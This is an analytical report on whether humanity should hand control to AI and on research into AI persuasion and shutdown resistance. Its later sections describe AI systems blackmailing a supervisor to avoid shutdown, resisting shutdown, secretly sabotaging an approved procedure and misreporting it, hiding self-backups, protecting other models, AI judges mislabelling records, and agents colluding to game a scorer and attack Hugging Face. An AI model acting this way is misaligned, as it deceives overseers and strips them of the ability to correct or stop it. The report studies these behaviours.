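The article contrasted these views with statements from two rival companies, neither of which had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Anthropic answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

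Mills also listed statements by Amodei. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI "in life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

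Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI governing society and an AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He opposed letting AI govern, even if it would be more efficient, for the same reason that he would oppose an efficient autocracy. He thought that letting AI complete tasks such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs could save many lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop some such uses. Axios stood by its report.

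Commentators disagreed about the denial. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, while *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argued that readers could reasonably infer support for handover from his writing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Most of the remarks Mills quoted are about particular tasks, so they fit Amodei's distinction. The passage about AI distributing resources is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but Amodei offered it only as one possibility.

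The executives publicly oppose handing governance to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a terrible idea". Altman had used nearly the same words about a gradual handover earlier that month. Amodei also complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies compete for customers and political support, so their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of what they will do.

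People in the dispute also confused the belief that handover would be good with the belief that nobody can prevent it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share an intuition that this is inevitable, not an opinion that it is good. Someone who expects handover but regrets it doesn't hold the view discussed here.

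### Handing over decisions but keeping the switch

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single self-driving car but less clear for a government that asks AI to draft the budget, assess benefit claims and plan policing. Each of these is a task, but an AI that did all of them would be doing much of the work of governing. Designing its own successor is the most important task an AI could be given, because it could then influence every later decision. Amodei said that this use may need limits. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026.

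The power to stop AI depends more on whether people can reverse a decision to rely on it. A city that lets AI drive its buses can return to human drivers if the buses start crashing, as long as it still has some. The argument from self-driving cars is therefore a good reason to let AI make the decisions it makes better than people do, but it gives no reason to make that arrangement permanent.

The only reason to put an AI in charge permanently would be that people might use the off switch badly. Suppose that putting an AI in charge is worth +100 if the AI is good and −1,000 if it is not. If people keep the switch, they stop a bad AI in time in eight cases out of ten, but also stop a good one by mistake in one case out of ten. Stopping either kind brings the value to 0.

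| How sure people are that the AI is good | Value of handing over permanently | Value of handing over but keeping the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 | 61 |
| 95% | 45 | 75.5 |
| 99% | 89 | 87.1 |
| 99.9% | 98.9 | 89.7 |

With these invented numbers, giving up the switch is better only if people are more than about 98.8% sure that the AI is good. If a bad AI would do ten times as much harm, they would have to be about 99.9% sure. Giving up the switch could therefore be right, but people would need to be very confident in the AI when the possible harm is very large.

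Whoever has the power to stop an AI could also abuse that power. A president might threaten to turn off an AI that was protecting a fair election. Requiring several people to agree to a shutdown would reduce that danger without making the AI impossible to stop.

### Consent that an AI has shaped

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a version of handover if people have first determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo (2026) quotes him in *Handing over humanity* and asks how anyone could determine that, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

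An AI that was good at changing minds could make people satisfied. They might be 99.9% sure of the AI because it deserved their trust or because it had manipulated them, and they would feel the same either way. So their agreement is good evidence that handing over control is right only if they reached it in a way that would have led them to refuse a bad AI.

Medical ethics has a useful standard for consent. Doctors generally treat a patient's consent as valid if the patient is capable of deciding, understands the treatment and the alternatives, and decides freely. By this standard, people would need information about the AI from sources it does not control before they could validly consent to a handover. In *AI 2027*, the committee's approval of Agent-5 fails this test because Agent-5 chose the evidence the committee saw.

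People would also need a real alternative. A patient who will die without surgery can still give valid consent, because the surgeon didn't cause the illness. The case would be different if the surgeon had poisoned the patient first. Similarly, if a company deliberately made a country unable to manage without its AI and then asked the country to put the AI in charge permanently, the country's agreement would do little to justify the handover.

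Another test is whether the AI's influence would still work if people knew all about it. The Machines in Asimov's story fail because they hide what they are doing to keep people from objecting. An AI that openly ran hospitals well for 20 years and became popular as a result would pass. Its record would have given people a reason to change their minds, which isn't manipulation.

But even an AI that succeeds without deceiving anyone could change what people want. Someone who has never made an important decision without AI may not care about being able to. Asking people to decide before they have lived with the AI would avoid this problem, but they would know very little about what they were agreeing to.

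Repeated elections are the usual way to deal with that trade-off. Voters can choose a government on limited information because they can remove it a few years later, and the losing side accepts the result partly because it may win next time. A permanent handover to AI would remove this protection. If 51% of the world's people voted for one, about four billion others would have to live under it with no prospect of reversing it.

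### People who are not yet born

A permanent handover would also bind everyone born afterwards. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the Earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after about 19 years. Madison replied that later generations benefit from what earlier ones built and may owe something in return. Defenders of a handover could say the same of an AI that had ended disease and war.

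John Stuart Mill considered a similar choice by one person in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should normally respect people's voluntary choices, but not a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because the signer gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting the choice. Handing control to a kind AI need not resemble slavery in other ways, but the people who did it would give up the same freedom, both for themselves and for others who had not agreed.

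Chin and colleagues propose a definition of control under which people don't need direct control over AI to control what they care about. Humanity could in principle reach its goals through an AI that it couldn't command. But the definition also requires that people be able to change their goals. If an AI gave people everything they wanted in 2030 and their grandchildren wanted something else, the grandchildren would have control only if the AI let them change course. Elon Musk has said that people will become "like pet Labradors", a fate that Samuel Butler had already imagined as comfortable. People in that position might be happy, but they would not have control in this sense if they couldn't change how they lived.

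Refusing handover also affects future people, but they could usually reverse the refusal unless it led to extinction. An employee of a large AI company made this kind of argument to Teslo. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone might die. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. The employee's argument therefore works only if people have already lost the power to stop AI development.

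## How well AI systems change people's minds

Hinton expects AI to talk people out of switching it off. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Researchers have now run several large experiments relevant to this disagreement, but most of them measured opinions that people could change without giving anything up.

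### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest test is a set of four experiments from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting the data.

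In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. Each then had a text chat, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned AI or human who tried to change their view. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Participants then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The "shift" below is how much further people moved towards the persuader's side than the control group did.

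The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy statements themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

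| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The last two rows of the table understate how much this helped, because the 4.6-point figure pools three experiments. In the first experiment alone, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points, so the gap narrowed by about two points. But the debaters themselves improved by only one point, which could be chance.

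Even the highest estimate for any individual human in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

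The AI raised more money than trained human canvassers did, which is evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The other part is about people acting against their own interests, and a gift of 21 pence to a children's charity is a weak test of that.

### Why speed mattered

The AI systems answered in less than a second and wrote 294 words per message on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI that had to write at human length and speed, averaging 55 words after a delay of 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

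People talked with both versions of the AI for about the same number of turns, but the fast one wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the slow one roughly 350. The fast one made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slow one.

This is a less sinister explanation of AI's advantage than the skill in manipulation that Hinton expects. If the AI had won by understanding people better, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote less. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by about half as much.

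The number of claims predicted how persuasive both humans and AI systems were. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. But they did not vary the number of claims directly. They changed length and delay together, so the experiment cannot show which of those mattered more, or prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the reader cares about. A long list might also look like a strong case because of its length. Someone persuaded by length alone has not weighed the arguments, so whether this kind of influence is manipulative depends partly on which explanation is right.

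Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Those whose AI partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied, and felt they had learned just as much.

If speed explains the advantage, an AI's overseers could easily defend against it by limiting the AI to a few sentences at a time, or by having it submit its case in writing and reading it the next day. But the slowed AI still shifted opinions by about 10 points, as much as some of the world's best debaters did after weeks of preparation. A hospital that bought an AI because it reacts quickly may also not want to slow it down.

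### What makes an AI more persuasive

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what developers could do to make AI more persuasive. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with samples of British adults totalling 76,977. The table gives the extra shift in opinion from each change.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift (points) |
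|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Using a later version of the same model (GPT-4o) that OpenAI had trained further | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and a model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations chose the most promising one. This method made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive AI without being a leading AI company.

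The small effect of tailoring is surprising, because many accounts of manipulation assume that an AI would exploit what it knows about its target. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. GPT-4 adapted its texts to each reader's profile, but they changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments did make it more persuasive.

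These results apply to AI that has only the information a short survey can collect, such as someone's age, party and initial opinion. An AI that had worked with an engineer for a year would have much more, including which colleagues the engineer trusts and which mistakes the engineer still worries about. Arguments tailored to those details could be more persuasive, but neither experiment tested them.

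In 2025, making AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

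The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Newer models may also avoid much of the inaccuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. That is only one model, but it suggests that fact-checking would be a weak defence against a persuasive AI, which could give its overseers many true reasons to leave it running and omit the one good reason to stop it.

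### Why earlier studies found less

Until recently, most evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, indistinguishable from zero. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes similar results, including an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages did about as well as those of professional consultants.

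The pooled studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Most of their comparisons also used a single written message, so the AI couldn't benefit from answering quickly and at length. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The old and new findings are therefore compatible. However, Hölbling and colleagues found large differences between studies and had too few studies to identify the cause with any confidence.

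AI also does better than political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The first measured support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A conversation with an AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the AI systems shifted opinion by 13.6 points and a video by 5.9, although the researchers took the video figure from an earlier study and had to adjust it.

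The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, so the extra time and attention probably explain some of the gap. The comparison is useful to a campaign that can get voters to talk to a chatbot, but many voters who would sit through an advertisement would never start such a conversation.

Chen and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that facts persuade best. In their first experiment, telling the AI to rely on information made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. So the number of claims may explain much of the difference between AI and humans in the 2026 experiments, but using more claims may not make every model more persuasive.

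### Manipulative methods and their success

The experiments so far measured persuasion of any kind, including honest argument. Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study published in March 2026. It covers nine experiments, all using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement.

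One group only read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them. The third group's AI also had a hidden goal, but the researchers told it to use manipulative methods. They measured how often the AI used such methods and, separately, how often people changed their minds or acted on what it had argued, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

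Another AI model searched the conversations about public policy for eight warning signs of manipulation, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version without those instructions. The researchers found no clear difference in how well the two versions changed opinions about policy, and both did better than the cards.

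The results for the other subjects were less clear-cut. With investments, the manipulative version was better than the other version at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing them. With supplements, it reversed more opinions. The researchers did not count warning signs in the investment or supplement conversations, so they could directly compare method and success only for policy.

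Some methods may put people off. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds if the AI had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had disparaged some other group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the cause may run the other way, since an AI might turn to guilt when someone is already resisting.

A safety test that only counts manipulative phrases could therefore pass a very effective model and fail a clumsy one. Such counts also depend heavily on what qualifies. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five AI models that nobody had asked to persuade anyone, and found a persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. But their list of techniques included appeals to logic, by far the most common, so a reply could count simply because it explained its advice.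 The researchers did not measure whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

The DeepMind team's measure of success has the opposite limitation, because it also counts people who accepted a good argument. Together, the two measures show that Gemini can manipulate and can change minds, but they don't show how often it changes minds by manipulating people.

### From opinions to decisions

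An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would have to change what its overseers do. Suppose an engineer will shut the AI down if their support for doing so is above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. If their support starts at 90, a 13-point drop leaves it at 77, and the engineer still shuts the AI down. If it starts at 60, the same drop leaves it at 47, and the AI stays on. A shift of this size could change the outcome in close cases but would rarely do so in clear ones.

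An average can also hide large differences between people. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that most people hardly moved and a few changed their minds completely. The second pattern would be more dangerous if an AI could choose whom to approach.

The rules for a shutdown might matter more than the AI's skill at persuasion. Suppose three engineers want to stop an AI, and it has a 48% chance of changing each one's mind, the rate at which AI won over opponents in the 2026 experiments. If they decide independently and any one of them may press the switch, the AI has to persuade all three, and its chance of preventing the shutdown is about 11%. If two must agree before anyone presses it, the AI has to persuade only two, and its chance rises to about 47%. Requiring several people to agree protects against a hasty release or a malicious shutdown, but it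 also makes it easier for an AI to prevent a shutdown through persuasion.

Real overseers would also have more at stake than the people in these experiments, who did not know the persuader and mostly gave opinions on policies they could not influence. An engineer would have professional duties and might fear being blamed for a disaster. But a false alarm can also do harm, so higher stakes do not always make it harder to persuade people to wait. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games had resolved to say no, a task that nobody in the policy experiments had.

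**How long the effect lasts.** In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

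This decay would not help an engineer who has to decide immediately. It matters more for decisions that could take months of debate, such as withdrawing a system from service or stopping development across the field. But a widely used AI could keep talking to people throughout those months, and the researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Overseers would usually know that they were talking to an AI, and might know that it had a reason to avoid being shut down, but the evidence is mixed on whether such knowledge makes people harder to persuade. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that labelling a text as written by AI can make it less persuasive, but later research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found no such reduction. Telling people what an AI is trying to do may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that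 disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive.

A shopping experiment is less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 keen readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles had been secretly marked, at random, as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. But an engineer who has seen signs of a fault has more reason to resist a chatbot's persuasion than most people have to resist its book recommendation.

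Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide what they were doing. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, so concealment removed more than half of the chatbot's advantage over the search engine. It also lowered the share who noticed any bias, from 22.3% to 14.6%. An AI that had to avoid suspicion might also have to give up some influence to do so. If it tried to influence ten people separately, and each had a 14.6% chance of noticing, there would be a 79% chance that at least one did. Trained overseers looking for manipulation would presumably notice more often than shoppers, although a more capable AI might also hide it better.

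**An opposing AI.** In the 2026 experiments, the debaters and the AI systems never argued with each other. Each talked to different people, who heard only one side. A company could have a second AI argue for shutdown, producing claims as quickly as the first. That might cancel the first AI's advantage of speed, or it might leave the engineer with 74 claims and no time to check them. None of the persuasion experiments described here included an opposing AI.

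### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can argue real overseers out of shutting it down. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) graded how AI models reply when they learn that they will be shut down, and counted pleading, bargaining and playing on the user's guilt as resistance, but it didn't measure whether those replies would persuade anyone. A well-known test discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gave Claude 4 fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down, so there was no real supervisor to persuade. In other experiments, robots with scripted lines have asked people not to switch them off, which tests whether people feel sympathy more than whether an argument can persuade them.

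A good experiment on whether AI can talk people out of stopping it would use trained operators who are responsible for a system they care about, and who lose something if they stop it wrongly or wrongly leave it running. They would have written rules for when to stop the system and would know that it might argue against being stopped. Some systems would be faulty and others sound, so that the experiment could distinguish operators who were fooled from those who had good reasons to leave the system on.

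Suppose operators who see only a system's records stop 80 out of 100 faulty systems. If operators who also talk to the AI stop only 50, that would strongly support the claim that an AI could persuade its overseers not to stop it, especially if the effect survived a warning, a day's delay and a rival AI arguing for shutdown. If they still stop about 80 faulty systems and wrongly stop fewer sound ones, the AI has helped them decide better.

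If operators kept stopping about 80 faulty systems however capable the AI became, that would be evidence against the claim. One such result with today's models would be weak evidence about superintelligence, but a flat trend over several generations of models would be harder to dismiss. An AI hiding its abilities could also produce a flat trend, so the researchers would have to train some models specifically to win these arguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for politics in 2025, rather than wait to see whether a model tries.

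## Whether AI systems try to avoid being shut down

An AI that could talk its overseers out of stopping it would threaten human control only if it tried to do so. "Shutdown resistance" is any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its shutdown or replacement, whatever the reason. A system might resist because it values its own survival, because it has misread its instructions or because it wants to finish its work. Researchers have seen many AI systems get round limits that people set for them, but it is harder to establish why the systems do this.

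### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic ran experiments called "Agentic Misalignment", in which AI models worked for invented companies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the best-known one. From fictional emails, Claude 4 could work out that the supervisor who planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

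Models from other companies also resorted to blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The Jerusalem Post reports that models were most likely to misbehave in this way when they faced replacement or a conflict between their assigned goals, and that they often disobeyed explicit instructions.

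These rates come from one fictional scenario that included a deadline, a secret and someone to blackmail, so they do not show how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. The behaviour was also coercion rather than manipulation, and it might have made a real supervisor more eager to switch the system off.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model could not use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name.

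Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well and required much less text, although these conversations hardly resembled the tests.

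The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. But a model can pass a test without becoming safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Part of its good score may also have come from detecting the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of having detected an evaluation.

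### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much simpler test with no secrets or villains. It asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

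These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if doing so interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

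A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. None resisted once the team explained exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models it was shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after learning that. This is good evidence that, at least in this task, the models had mostly been confused about what people wanted.

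David Thorstad gives further reasons for caution in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The models did no significant harm, the evidence comes from a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after the extra instructions came from one model out of 13. However, the three models that resisted without those instructions were also the most capable, which makes his last point less reassuring. Even a low rate of resistance could matter to a company that ran many copies of a system. If it asked 1,000 copies to stop and 2% resisted, 20 would still be running.

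The company could avoid the problem by using a shutdown method that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, such as having an operator cut the power from outside. Palisade's test relied on a program that the models could get round.

### What newer models did in staged tests

Lynch and colleagues tested more than a dozen newer models in the summer of 2026. They invented workplaces, had another AI play the people in them, and ran their main scenarios 20 times with each model.

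In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research assistant on a fictional project to remove part of a model's ability to reflect on itself. Gemini objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw consent to its training. When the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only after the leader asked directly whether the run had followed the approved plan.

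Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to hide interference, and it did so once. The remaining ten models never hid interference in a combined 200 runs, but each interfered openly in some, from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both open and hidden interference override the people in charge, but people can reverse interference they know about.

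Another case more closely resembled a wish to survive. The researchers told Gemini to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wrap up its work, its reasoning included, "I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies. When it was told to remove the public backup, it removed the visible request for copies but secretly made another backup.

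Saving those files did not help complete the assigned work, so this behaviour is harder to explain as eagerness to finish a task. However, it is one case from a deliberate search for bad behaviour. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until a model misbehaved, so their results show that a behaviour can happen, not how common it is. Twenty runs can also miss bad behaviour. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten, on average, has a 12% chance of completing all 20 without misbehaving.

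### Models that protect other models

An AI might also interfere with the shutdown of a different AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, reports that all eight models tested acted to protect themselves and other models. The models variously introduced deliberate errors, changed settings to disable shutdown, pretended to follow instructions, or copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) elsewhere. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI.

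Nobody had asked the models to protect anyone, so an attempt to complete an assigned task does not explain this behaviour. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may be copying a human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The behaviour was more common when models had information that other models existed in the scenario.

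This matters because many plans for controlling AI, including Narayanan and Kapoor's, use one system to monitor another. A monitor that covered for the other system would be of little use.

Lynch and colleagues found a related problem in AI judges, models that grade the behaviour of other models. The judges read 18 records in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. They had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

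The researchers varied what they told the judges about the consequences of each label. When they told Claude Mythos Preview that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When they told it that the "compliant" label would do so, it gave the wrong label only 16.7% of the time. The records were the same, so the expected consequence must have influenced its answers. Allowing the judge to decline reduced wrong labels to 4.4%, but other Claude models still gave the wrong label in up to 26.7% of cases.

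Judges from other companies were wrong much less often, although the researchers had chosen records about values that Claude models tend to defend. A company can't properly retrain a faulty AI if its AI judges misreport what they see, even if many people would sympathise with the reason, such as preserving a refusal to help with surveillance. Such misreporting is also the closest these experiments come to an AI influencing its successors, as Bostrom imagined.

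### Getting a person to act instead

A model that cannot do something itself may still be able to help a person do it. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude raised the problem with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. Claude later tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

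Claude then turned to a worried junior researcher called Jenny. It gave her the evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the false result and offered to support her if she acted. It also warned her of the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually posted a question that Claude had helped write, worded so that she wouldn't look like a whistleblower.

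It is doubtful whether Claude manipulated Jenny. It gave her real evidence and was open about the danger, but it also kept returning with urgent news while she hesitated. An AI played Jenny, so the experiment cannot show that a real employee would have gone along. Claude was trying to correct a false safety claim, not to avoid shutdown, but an AI trying to avoid shutdown could use a sympathetic employee in the same way.

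Outside the laboratory, an AI agent offered a change to a widely used software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This is a rare real-world case of an AI trying to influence someone with power over its work, though he could not switch it off.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known incident began with a test of hacking skill at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. The investigators examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

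On 8 July, an agent that had decided it could not solve its task legitimately set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, and they soon found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. Eventually, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used the board to help one another.

They had the answers but thought they might still fail, because they had read about the test and wrongly believed from this that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. So they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked, mislead it and hide signs of cheating in their records. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

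OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators found agents looking for solutions and useful credentials, but the most common reason the agents gave was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

Some agents gave up their own runs after other agents recruited them to submit their work early, so that the group could learn from what the scorer did. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive as an individual. It fits better with Bostrom's point that a program may not care about any particular copy of itself, but the agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep a group of AIs running.

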